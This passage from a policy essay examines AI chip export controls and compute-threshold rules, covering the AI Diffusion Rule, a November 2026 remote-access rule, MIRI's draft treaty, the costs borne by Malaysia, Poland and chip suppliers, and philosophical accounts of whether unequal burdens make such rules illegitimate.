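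The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, raised a different kind of worry, about tracking. It required location verification for exported chips in certain export-control categories, which included the most powerful gaming cards as well as data-centre chips. Cards sold within the United States were exempt, but a manufacturer that adds the feature for export may find it cheaper to include it in every card.

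The most discussed way to verify a chip's location is to time how long it takes to answer servers in known places. This can suggest which country the chip is in but not which house, so it would reveal much less than a phone does. Remote shutdown would be more intrusive, and Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that building kill switches into chips would give hackers a weakness to exploit. The bill didn't require a kill switch, but a hobbyist might still reasonably ask who could add one later, since the owner can't easily inspect what a chip's firmware does.

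### Why the burden may spread

All these costs depend on where the rules set their thresholds today, and better algorithms may pressure governments to move those thresholds. If training a model with a given capability takes F operations now, and algorithms improve by a factor of g each year, it will take F/gᵗ operations after t years.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that g is about six. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then estimated how much extra compute raises capability, using three families of Meta's Llama models, each with models of different sizes trained by similar methods. They attributed the progress that compute couldn't explain to better algorithms and data.

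If g is six, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP (10²⁶/216) in three years. At the previous section's prices, the cost falls from $140 million to about $640,000. This assumes that chips don't get cheaper, so the real fall could be larger.

The estimate is very uncertain. Depending on which Llama family they used, Ho and colleagues got anything from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a narrower range of two to six, from an earlier study. The differences compound quickly:

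| Yearly improvement in algorithms | FLOP needed after three years | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | $140 million |
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | $17 million |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $5.1 million |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | $640,000 |
| 50 times | 8 × 10²⁰ | $1,100 |

The calculation also assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate for small training runs as for large ones. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't have enough data to test this, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt it. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations from small models one at a time, but even after adding other studies' findings, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest seems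 to come from improvements that only help in large training runs. In their experiments, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was about eight times as efficient as its predecessor at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one.

If these findings are right, algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones, and the cost of a given capability may fall more slowly as it approaches what a small lab can afford. But the experiments used very small models, with at most 29 million parameters, so the results for frontier scale are extrapolations. The cost could plausibly fall sixfold each year, but a slower fall is quite possible.

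Even at the table's middle rate of progress, sixfold a year, a government that wanted reports on every model with the abilities that now take 10²⁶ FLOP would have to cut its threshold to 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP within three years. Harvard's cluster, if it consisted of H100s, could do a run of that size in 12 days. Reporting would still cost about $52,000 a year, but that would rise from less than 0.04 per cent of the cost of the run to 8 per cent. In five years, a lab with four H100s could train a model with the same abilities in about 100 days.

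A threshold that stays at 10²⁶ spares these labs, but it covers a shrinking share of the models with the abilities that worried the government. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that level suggests this is already happening at large companies. Any training threshold also misses hobbyists who run a capable model after its developer publishes the weights, because they don't have to train anything.

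### Should thresholds follow capabilities or the frontier?

One reply is that governments shouldn't keep regulating the same capabilities as the compute needed to reach them falls, because unfamiliar dangers are most likely to appear at the frontier. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that continued for three years, the largest run would use about 125 times as much compute as today's. A government could raise its threshold along with the frontier and permanently exempt small developers.

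Under this approach, the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the first cheap model with it is useful. Suppose a frontier model becomes able to find serious flaws in banking software. Regulators hear about it, and banks can use the model to fix their software before a start-up can train an equivalent for $640,000. The ability is then less dangerous by the time more people have it.

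This is a strong argument for reporting duties, but it depends on defences improving in time. Banks can patch their software, but no similar fix protects people from an engineered virus, and a model that helps someone make one stays dangerous even when better models exist. A government could address such dangers by regulating the physical materials instead of the training run, which would leave most AI developers alone. If it concludes that the danger lies in the model itself and that no defence will work, it has to lower the threshold or give up on controlling the capability.

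### What a stricter agreement would ask of small users

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that the danger lies in the models. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose leaders argue that using current methods to build AI far more capable than humans would lead to human extinction. They drafted a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. They accept that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it.

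The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $1.4 million at the previous section's prices. It would also ban further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, or about $140,000. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code, give officials supervised access to its data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10²² FLOP, or about $14,000, developers could train freely. Officials could make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

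Most academics would be below the approval threshold, but not all. Pythia-6.9B has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text. Training it took about 1.2 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Khandelwal and colleagues, who included the model in their tests, estimated that eight H100s could train it in 32 days. A doctoral student with that hardware could therefore need permission from two governments for a single experiment.

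The treaty would also require countries to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to keep it in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues set this limit partly to protect ordinary users. They point out that very few individuals own that many chips and that nobody would exceed the limit with a few old games consoles. Reaching it would take about 48 RTX 4090s, measured by TPP. But countries would also have to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above the equivalent of one H100, and three RTX 4090s are enough to reach that threshold.

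Three standard servers with eight H100s each would count as a cluster if a university kept them in the same building. The university could keep its chips, but it might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too onerous, because people who rent cloud computing already work this way. That is a fair point about convenience, but it doesn't address the cost of the move or a researcher's reluctance to let inspectors monitor unpublished work.

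Falling costs also threaten the treaty's protection for hobbyists. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold a year. At that rate, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years, and to a single RTX 4090 in about three and a half. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they say it would be morally undesirable to try.

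Their solution is to restrict research that makes training cheaper. If the restrictions worked, home computers could stay unmonitored. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and they would leave work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, unrestricted. They recognise that banning research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". The restrictions would burden academics who study training methods, because the draft would forbid countries to assist prohibited research by publishing it, teaching it or supervising students who do it.

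## What do chip export controls cost US allies and other third countries?

Chip export controls have so far cost most American allies little that anyone can measure. The AI Diffusion Rule offended several European governments, but the United States never enforced it. The November 2026 chip rule is in force and could hurt Malaysia badly, but it is only two weeks old. Companies that sell chips and chipmaking machines, many of them American, have had the clearest losses.

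### How the AI Diffusion Rule would have worked

In 2024, a company in Portugal or Brazil could buy AI chips from Nvidia without a licence. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have ended that by requiring a licence for advanced chips worldwide and exempting some buyers, depending on which of three tiers their country was in.

The top tier had 18 members besides the United States. Ten were in the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland), and the other eight were Britain, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally have kept buying chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. BIS said it had chosen places whose governments worked to stop chips leaking to rivals, and whose companies were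 likely to use AI in ways that served the security of the United States and its allies. The existing strict controls stayed in place for the bottom tier, which was made up of China, Russia, Iran and about 20 others.

That left about 150 countries in the middle. Each had the same national limit, whatever its size: 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027. Officials would normally have approved licences until a country reached its limit, and refused them after that. At the limit, India would have had one H100 for every 29,000 people, and Malta one for every 11.

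| Route for a middle-tier country | Limit (million TPP) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| National limit, 2025–2027 | 790 | 50,000 |
| National limit after an agreement with Washington | 1,580 | 100,000 |
| Approved data-centre company, per country, in 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Small orders didn't count towards the national limit, but the exporter had to ship directly to the buyer, so a university that bought its servers through a local distributor couldn't have used the exemption. A data-centre company could apply for approved status, which came with strict security conditions and its own allowance, even in a country that had no agreement with Washington to double the limit. BIS set these allowances about a year behind what it thought the most advanced models would need.

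BIS planned to apply the national limit on a first-come basis, counting licensed chips until a country reached it. One large data centre could have used up a country's allowance. Later buyers would then have had to keep their orders small or get approved status.

American cloud companies had an easier route. Once approved, they could build in most of the world, as long as they kept at least half their AI computing power in the United States, at least three quarters in the top tier as a whole, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that tier. A company with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Poland, which is more than Poland's national limit. Polish researchers could have rented those chips, but an American company would have owned them.

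### Poland's grievance and Poland's loss

The rule put ten of the European Union's 27 members in the top tier. The other 17, including Austria, Greece, Portugal and every country that has joined since 2004, were in the middle. PISM's *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), an analysis from a foreign-policy institute in Warsaw, called this inconsistent with the idea of a common market. Goods are supposed to move freely between Germany and Poland, but to buy chips without a licence, a German company would have had to certify that it wouldn't pass them to a Polish company without American permission.

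A material loss is much harder to find. PISM put the number of advanced GPUs in Poland at around 5,000, mainly in universities and research centres, which is a tenth of the national limit. BIS meant to count only exports made after the rule took effect, so those 5,000 would probably not have counted towards the limit. At the speed assumed earlier, a single cluster of 50,000 H100s, roughly the full limit, could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days.

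PISM judged the short-term consequences minor, but it was concerned that 50,000 chips would eventually be too few for Polish companies to build leading models, so Poland might have to import such models. That forecast can't be checked, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed it in November 2026. Poland lost no chips to the rule, but Polish officials learned that Washington trusted their country less than Germany, for reasons that PISM found unclear.

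The limit would have mattered more to countries with bigger plans. In May 2025, Reuters reported a preliminary deal that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, ten times what the rule would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years. In July 2026, BIS gave the UAE's government and approved companies there access to advanced chips without a licence (BIS 2026). A country's access can therefore change greatly within 18 months, depending on what its government negotiates.

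### What the November 2026 chip rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It sets no national limit, but the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system.

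Companies with a US headquarters or an American parent don't need this licence as long as the exporter reports the transaction. Suppose a Malaysian company and an American one each want to open a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, with 2,000 H100s. The American company can take delivery as soon as Nvidia can supply the chips, while the Malaysian one has to wait for a licence. If the Malaysian company could have rented out the chips 60 per cent of the time at $2 an hour each, it loses about $1.75 million in revenue for every month it waits.

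The rule's other main requirement applies worldwide, including to American companies. Exporters need a licence for chips that they know a data centre will use to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s, or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each. The threshold is far below what frontier training requires, since 760 H100s would take about ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

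BIS will judge these applications case by case, so this isn't a ban. It also exempted recommender systems, the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A data centre in Johor that helps a Chinese retailer suggest products can carry on without a licence.

Regardless of how much they lose, operators can object that renting chips to Chinese companies was legal when they built their businesses around it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its rules did not cover providing computing power over the cloud. Morrison Foerster says the new rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier arrangements were legal.

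### Is diversion a real problem?

BIS chose the five countries because it sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will be diverted to buyers who aren't allowed to have them. In a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their best guess was 140,000, nearly three times the AI Diffusion Rule's national limit. The range is wide because outsiders know so little about the smuggling, but the concern is serious because even 10,000 chips would be enough for a large cluster.

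The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in South-East Asia to Chinese customers. American investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Singapore has looked into possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country to Malaysia. On 24 November 2026, the United States added Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its trade blacklist.

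Requiring a licence for shipments to Malaysia helps address smuggling, because officials can check a buyer before the chips leave. It doesn't address remote access, where a Chinese company rents chips openly, so BIS added the data-centre requirement. If the goal is to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use, controlling shipments alone is not enough.

The choice of countries is easier to question. The Megaspeed case gives BIS a reason to scrutinize South-East Asia, but no reason to suspect Brazil. Exempting American companies also makes some sense, because American courts can reach them and their executives more easily. But every local company, including the honest ones, then bears the cost because of what a few others may have done.

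### What Malaysia may lose

Malaysia has the most at stake. Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing accounted for 35.2 per cent of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026, with 86 projects worth RM123.5 billion (roughly US$31 billion). CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts the total since 2021 at nearly US$100 billion.

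These figures show Malaysia's exposure, but only part of it is at risk. Many of the data centres serve customers outside China or host social media and online shopping. The United States is also Malaysia's largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion compared with China's RM38 billion, and American-owned projects don't need the new country licence.

The only loss quantified so far is in share prices. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that shares in one company, MN Holdings, fell by as much as 19.35 per cent on 17 November. Anyone who sold at that point lost money, but a share price reflects what investors expect to happen, and a one-day low may reflect panic as much as judgement.

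The most pessimistic forecast comes from an unnamed person in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian data-centre project. He told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-East Asia "may not happen". He also said that operators may have contracted for large amounts of electricity before they had the demand for it, to lock in the price, with half of it reserved for Chinese clients. If so, some of that capacity might never have come into use even without the rule.

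Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, was more moderate. He said that investors had become more selective but had not left the market, and that projects that relied heavily on Chinese customers might struggle to find funding. This selective tightening seems more likely than a general collapse. The outcome depends mostly on how quickly BIS grants licences, and there is no record yet to judge that by.

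### Dutch, Japanese and South Korean suppliers

Unlike Malaysia, the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines are affected as sellers, because they supply China with products the United States wants to keep out. The US government has pressed the Netherlands and Japan to adopt their own controls, and both did so in 2023.

The Dutch government has never allowed ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines, to sell its most advanced models to China. In January 2024, ASML expected new restrictions on its older machines to affect 10 to 15 per cent of its Chinese sales. Yet its annual reports show that sales to China rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion, or 36 per cent of its revenue, in 2024.

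Chinese factories were buying as many of ASML's permitted machines as they could, partly to make ordinary chips and partly because they feared tighter rules. Some of these orders would probably have come later anyway. ASML might also have sold even more without the controls. Its accounts don't include the sales that the controls prevented, so the true cost is unknown.

Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, had a similar experience. Japan placed export controls on 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and a year later China accounted for about half of the company's sales. Both companies now depend heavily on sales to China that further controls could block. ABC News reports that American senators have proposed making allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. At 2024 sales levels, ASML would lose about €1 billion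 in annual revenue for every 10% drop in its sales to China.

The controls affect South Korea because its chipmakers have factories in China. Samsung makes much of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes much of its working memory in Wuxi. When the United States restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022, it gave both companies exemptions to keep these factories running. In August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the exemptions, then gave the companies permission for 2026 only. Neither company had to close a factory, but a memory factory takes years to pay for itself, and a one-year permit makes it hard to plan that far ahead.

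In December 2024, the United States also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Samsung's operating profit fell by more than half in the second quarter of 2025, and the company partly blamed American limits on AI chips for China. It also wrote down the value of unsold stock, so it isn't clear how much of the fall the controls caused. SK Hynix, which sells most of its advanced memory to Nvidia, made record profits that year.

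China's retaliation has spread the costs to more countries. In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published its controls, Beijing announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. The requirement applied to buyers everywhere, including companies in countries with no controls of their own.

### What American suppliers have lost

The most careful estimate of suppliers' losses covers American companies. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) used supply-chain records to find the American suppliers of Chinese companies that the United States had put under export controls. They then compared the suppliers' share prices with the prices expected from movements in the wider market.

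Affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent more than expected around the export control announcements. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the total loss was $130 billion. These figures imply that the average supplier was worth about $34 billion, so large companies account for most of the total. Suppliers' profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell afterwards, which suggests that investors were right to expect some damage.

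The study also found that American suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers that weren't under controls, and didn't replace them with new customers at home or in friendly countries. Companies seem to have decided that some legal business wasn't worth the risk, much as the IEEE did when it briefly barred Huawei's reviewers.

The $130 billion is a change in what investors thought the companies were worth, not a yearly cost, and it covers controls on Chinese firms in many industries, not just chips. It excludes suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose losses could be larger or smaller.

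In April 2025, Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion charge for chips and commitments related to the H20, a slower model it had designed for China. The charge turned out to be $4.5 billion, because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials. Nvidia also said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter, and predicted $8 billion in lost sales for the next. The $4.5 billion is a recorded loss, but the lost sales are Nvidia's estimates of what customers would have bought, and it was lobbying against the controls.

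Nvidia has since done very well with little business from China. Nvidia (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that its licensed sales of AI chips to China in that quarter were $2.4 billion, just over 2 per cent of the data-centre total. When other buyers are waiting for chips, a company that can't sell to China can sell much of its output elsewhere, though not always the models it designed for Chinese customers.

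Nvidia has stopped shipping AI chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes this as a sign of trouble for the licensing agreement between Washington and Beijing. Because the company still had American approval to sell, counting all the revenue it gives up as a cost of the controls would be misleading.

### Who gains?

American cloud companies gain most directly from the November 2026 rule. In the five listed countries, they can get chips without the licence that their local competitors need. A Brazilian bank that wants AI computing soon may find it easier to rent from Amazon than from a Brazilian company that is waiting for its chips. How much business will move is still uncertain. However, American companies now need licences to serve large Chinese customers from data centres abroad.

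The January 2026 policy on chip sales to China also gives American buyers priority. According to the Federal Register, a seller can ship China at most half as many units of a given chip as it ships to US customers. This guarantees that most of the supply stays in the United States, but buyers in Europe and Asia get no similar protection.

Chinese chipmakers have gained a protected market. Cambricon, which designs AI chips in Beijing, had more than 40 times as much revenue in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier. In October 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said his company's share of China's advanced-chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. The Chinese government contributed to that fall by discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's products. But the controls also hinder Chinese chipmakers, who can't use the best foreign factories or buy the most advanced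 machines.

Some American chips have since reached China. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by August 2026, although the United States had approved up to 100,000 for each Chinese company. So Cambricon and its rivals faced less American competition than the licences allowed.

The US Treasury receives a share of these sales. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. If the tariff applied to the full price, sales of $2.4 billion would have raised $600 million in a quarter, which the federal government spends in less than an hour. The tariff matters less for its revenue than for its effect on trust, because a government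 that says a sale is dangerous and then takes a quarter of the proceeds invites doubts about its reasons.

The UAE has gained too, at least relative to other countries that trade in chips. Its approved companies can now import advanced chips without a licence, while companies in Singapore, a long-standing close partner of the United States, need one. This gives investors who want to build outside the United States a new reason to prefer the UAE.

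### How unequal was access without controls?

Most countries had very little AI computing power before the United States restricted their purchases. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024) mapped where the largest cloud companies offered GPUs. It found that a small group of mostly rich countries hosted chips suited to training advanced models, a second group had older chips better suited to running models, and most of the world had none from these companies.

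Later work by the same Oxford researchers, which the New York Times published in June 2025, found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations used for AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in a dataset of the largest machines, and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's machines, so these shares are approximate.

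Export controls can't explain most of this gap. Kenya and Portugal could buy H100s without a licence throughout the period these studies cover. They lacked enough money, cheap electricity or local demand to attract a large data centre. At about $31,000 per chip, a full national allowance under the AI Diffusion Rule would have cost nearly $1.6 billion. That is more than a tenth of Rwanda's annual economic output, so Rwanda would have run out of money long before it reached the limit.

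The controls matter most to the few countries that were starting to catch up. India's public AI programme had secured about 38,000 GPUs by the end of 2025. Not all were powerful enough to count toward India's limit under the AI Diffusion Rule, but a few more years of growth would have brought the country close to it. Malaysia had attracted investment, customers and electricity contracts, but its own companies now need US permission to get the chips.

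## When does an unfair share of the costs make a rule illegitimate?

Brazilians had no vote in the American elections that led to the November 2026 chip rule. Suppose an honest data-centre company in São Paulo orders 2,000 H100s and American officials refuse the licence. The company loses revenue, and Brazil has less computing power than it otherwise would. Many people would call that unfair. Calling it illegitimate is a stronger claim, because it means the United States had no right to do it. Whether that is true depends on what gives a government the right to make rules.

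### Is the United States governing Brazil at all?

An American official might answer that legitimacy is irrelevant because Nvidia has no duty to sell to everyone, and a shopkeeper who turns down a sale isn't governing the customer. Similarly, some philosophers see authority as a liberty to issue and enforce rules, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, while others see it as a right that gives people a duty to obey. The United States could have that liberty even if no Brazilian had a duty to co-operate.

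But American export law does more than a shopkeeper can. It restricts what buyers do with chips after the sale, and it covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. BIS has also warned that governments could face import restrictions if they tolerate evasion. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines ruling as making rules and trying to secure compliance by attaching costs to breaking them or benefits to following them. By that definition, the United States is to some extent ruling Brazilian companies, and it needs to justify doing so.

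### Raz: authority as a service

People usually follow the dose on a medicine's label because guessing would be less likely to make them well. The philosopher of law Joseph Raz thought legitimate authority works in much the same way. Under his "normal justification thesis", described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, an authority is justified if people are likely to act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by weighing those reasons themselves. The directive then replaces most of their own weighing.

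The owner of the São Paulo company has reasons of her own not to supply smugglers or help anyone train a model that could cause a disaster. She doesn't know what American investigators know about a customer in Singapore. If she would make fewer mistakes by following their blacklist than by judging customers herself, then on Raz's account the list has some authority over her.

It is harder to say the same about the refusal of her own licence. If the refusal is meant to keep China behind the United States, it serves a goal she may not share, since China is Brazil's largest trading partner. A Japanese company might well share that goal, so on Raz's account the same rule could have authority over the Japanese company but not over the Brazilian one.

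In *The Problem of Authority*, his 2006 restatement, Raz also required that getting the right answer be more important than deciding for oneself. Preventing an engineered pandemic plausibly meets this condition. Brazil's industrial policy is a less plausible case, because Brazilians may be entitled to decide it for themselves even if they decide badly.

Raz's test does not separately require a rule to distribute its costs fairly. A rule could put a heavy burden on Brazil and still pass if Brazil's own reasons supported complying. Unfairness would matter indirectly, because Brazil would have less reason to carry its part if other countries escaped the burden and the danger remained.

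### Buchanan and Keohane: a standard for global institutions

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which make rules for people who can't vote them out. They proposed three main conditions for legitimacy. An institution must be minimally morally acceptable, meaning it doesn't persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence. It must provide benefits that people can't otherwise get. It must also have integrity, meaning its actions don't grossly depart from its stated goals and procedures.

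Refusing a company 2,000 GPUs doesn't violate a basic human right, so the chip rule meets the condition of minimal acceptability, but its benefit is uncertain. Buchanan and Keohane think an institution's legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do significantly better without excessive costs of switching. BIS would therefore need some reason to think that licensing shipments to Brazil prevents more diversion than, for example, inspecting Brazilian data centres.

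Their example of a failure of integrity is the IMF in the 1990s, which relaxed its lending standards for countries with rich and powerful patrons. An export office that relaxed its security standards for the countries with the most money to invest would have the same problem. The exemption that the United Arab Emirates negotiated gives other governments a reason to ask what the standards are. It doesn't prove that they were relaxed in exchange for investment, because the UAE may have offered better safeguards than others could.

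Buchanan and Keohane also presume that an institution is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democratic states. Brazil is a democracy, and its government has not agreed to the chip rule. This standard is arguably meant for international organisations, and a single country's export office has no members to consent. But they point out that weak states have less to fear from powerful states within institutions than from powerful states acting outside them, so it would be odd if the United States could escape the standard by acting alone.

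### Scharpf: participation and results

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided democratic legitimacy into "input" legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in decisions, and "output" legitimacy, which comes from results that serve their common interest. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) pointed out that both are threatened when one country's decisions affect another. His example was the German central bank, whose interest rates could put French workers out of work even though French voters had no say in setting them.

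The São Paulo company is in the same position as those French workers. American elections give the chip rule input legitimacy in the United States but not in Brazil. Its output legitimacy in Brazil depends on whether it helps Brazilians, and it could protect Americans without doing so. Scharpf (2003) argued in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* that neither kind of legitimacy can fully make up for a lack of the other, and that a policy needs more justification when it damages more important interests. A rule that delays one data centre by a month therefore needs less justification than one that keeps a country out of advanced AI for a decade.

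A world vote on chip controls wouldn't necessarily make them more legitimate. Scharpf thought that majority rule is legitimate only among people who share enough of an identity for the majority to care about the minority's welfare. If Indian, Chinese and American voters outvoted Brazilians on who gets chips, the Brazilians might feel no more obliged to comply than they do now.

Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010) added "throughput" to Scharpf's two categories. Throughput is the quality of the process between participation and results, including its accountability, transparency and openness to consultation. The United States could include Brazilian companies in this more modest way by offering them a hearing and written reasons, without giving them a vote.

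### Who ought to pay?

A government can have the right to make a rule and still distribute its costs unfairly. The most developed work on this problem is in climate ethics. *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* describes broad agreement in that field on three principles, which assign the costs to those who caused the problem, those who can afford to pay, or those who benefited from the activities that caused it. A fourth option is for everyone to pay the same amount.

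Suppose monitoring large training runs costs $10 million a year, and ten frontier labs with budgets of $10 billion each share the cost with 990 academic groups that have $100,000 each. If everyone pays the same amount, each owes $10,000, which is a tenth of an academic group's budget. If everyone pays the same percentage of their budget, each academic group owes about $10 and each lab about $1 million.

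Even asking everyone to give up the same percentage of their income can be unfair, as Shue argued in *Global environment and international inequality* (1999). Someone who earns $9,000 a year can give up a third and get by, but someone who earns $900 and needs $750 to survive can't. Shue therefore wanted richer parties to pay more, and thought it wrong to ask people without the essentials to pay anything.

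| Principle | Frontier labs | Academics | Chip-importing states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who create the risk pay | Most of the cost | Almost nothing | Little, unless their companies divert chips |
| Those who benefit pay | A large share, because they profit from the models | A small share | Something, if the rule makes them safer |
| Those able to pay do so | Most of the cost | Almost nothing | The UAE more than Brazil |
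| Everyone pays the same amount | A trivial sum | Up to a tenth of a small budget | The same for Brazil as for the UAE |

Dividing the costs between labs and academics is easy, because only equal payments would put much of the burden on academics. Dividing them between states is harder. *Distributing the burdens of climate change* (Page, 2008) showed that charging polluters and charging the rich give different results when a poor country has polluted heavily or a rich one has not. Malaysia is poorer than Norway, but American officials have blacklisted companies in Malaysia over suspected chip diversion. Malaysia would owe more than Norway if those who create the risk should pay, but less if those with money should.

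Page suggested applying the principles in sequence, so that wealth determines who pays, past benefit sets each payer's provisional share, and responsibility for the problem then adjusts that share. For compute rules, this would excuse most academics and leave the largest shares with frontier labs and big cloud companies. Companies that diverted chips would pay extra. Page also criticised schemes that treat each country as a single payer, because they overlook rich people in poor countries and poor people in rich ones. A licence requirement for all of Malaysia has a similar flaw, since it ignores differences within the country.

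The comparison with climate change has limits. Part of Shue's argument is that rich countries, which have emitted greenhouse gases for two centuries, should make up for the harm they have already done to others. The catastrophes that worry AI regulators are mostly in the future, so the comparison supports only a weaker version of the principle, in which whoever creates a risk pays to prevent it.

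People also disagree about who creates the risk. If the risk is an uncontrollable model, the American labs that do the largest training runs are the obvious candidates for who creates it. If the risk is Chinese military power, the US government would name Chinese buyers. An honest company in São Paulo isn't responsible for either risk.

### Do compute rules ration access by wealth?

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that compute rules measure the wrong thing and hurt the wrong people. It points out that Ukraine's army uses models about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on processors roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. A threshold based on training compute would miss such systems and might catch a huge model that nobody can use as a weapon.

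Gupta and Reddie conclude that the rules ration access by capital and alliances rather than by demonstrated risk. Large companies can afford secure buildings and staff to deal with evaluators, while small labs and public-interest researchers often can't. Poorer countries get what Gupta and Reddie call "security-through-scarcity", in which the rules hold back local developers and leave them renting from companies in richer countries. People in those poorer countries also face imported surveillance systems that use too little compute to be covered by the rules.

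Their point about measurement is stronger than their point about wealth. They give no figures for what compliance costs small labs, and on the Commerce Department's estimates, a reporting rule at 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost those labs almost nothing. The AI Diffusion Rule did ration access to chips, but mainly by alliance with the United States, so Switzerland had the same national limit as Bolivia, a much poorer country. In a market without rules, access to chips would still depend on money.

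Gupta and Reddie also overstate their case when they say that exposure to risk "shifts" towards poorer countries. Leaving a facial-recognition system outside a compute threshold doesn't make it more dangerous. The rules would shift risk only if governments neglected surveillance because they were focused on regulating compute, and the paper doesn't show that they have.

People can still fairly complain about whose problems are put first. Shue imagined a starving man whose neighbour asks him to stop looking for food and help mend a leaking roof, but doesn't offer him a meal. People who fear being wrongly arrested because of a police camera more than they fear a rogue AI model could make the same complaint if the US government asks them to go without chips but offers no help with the cameras.

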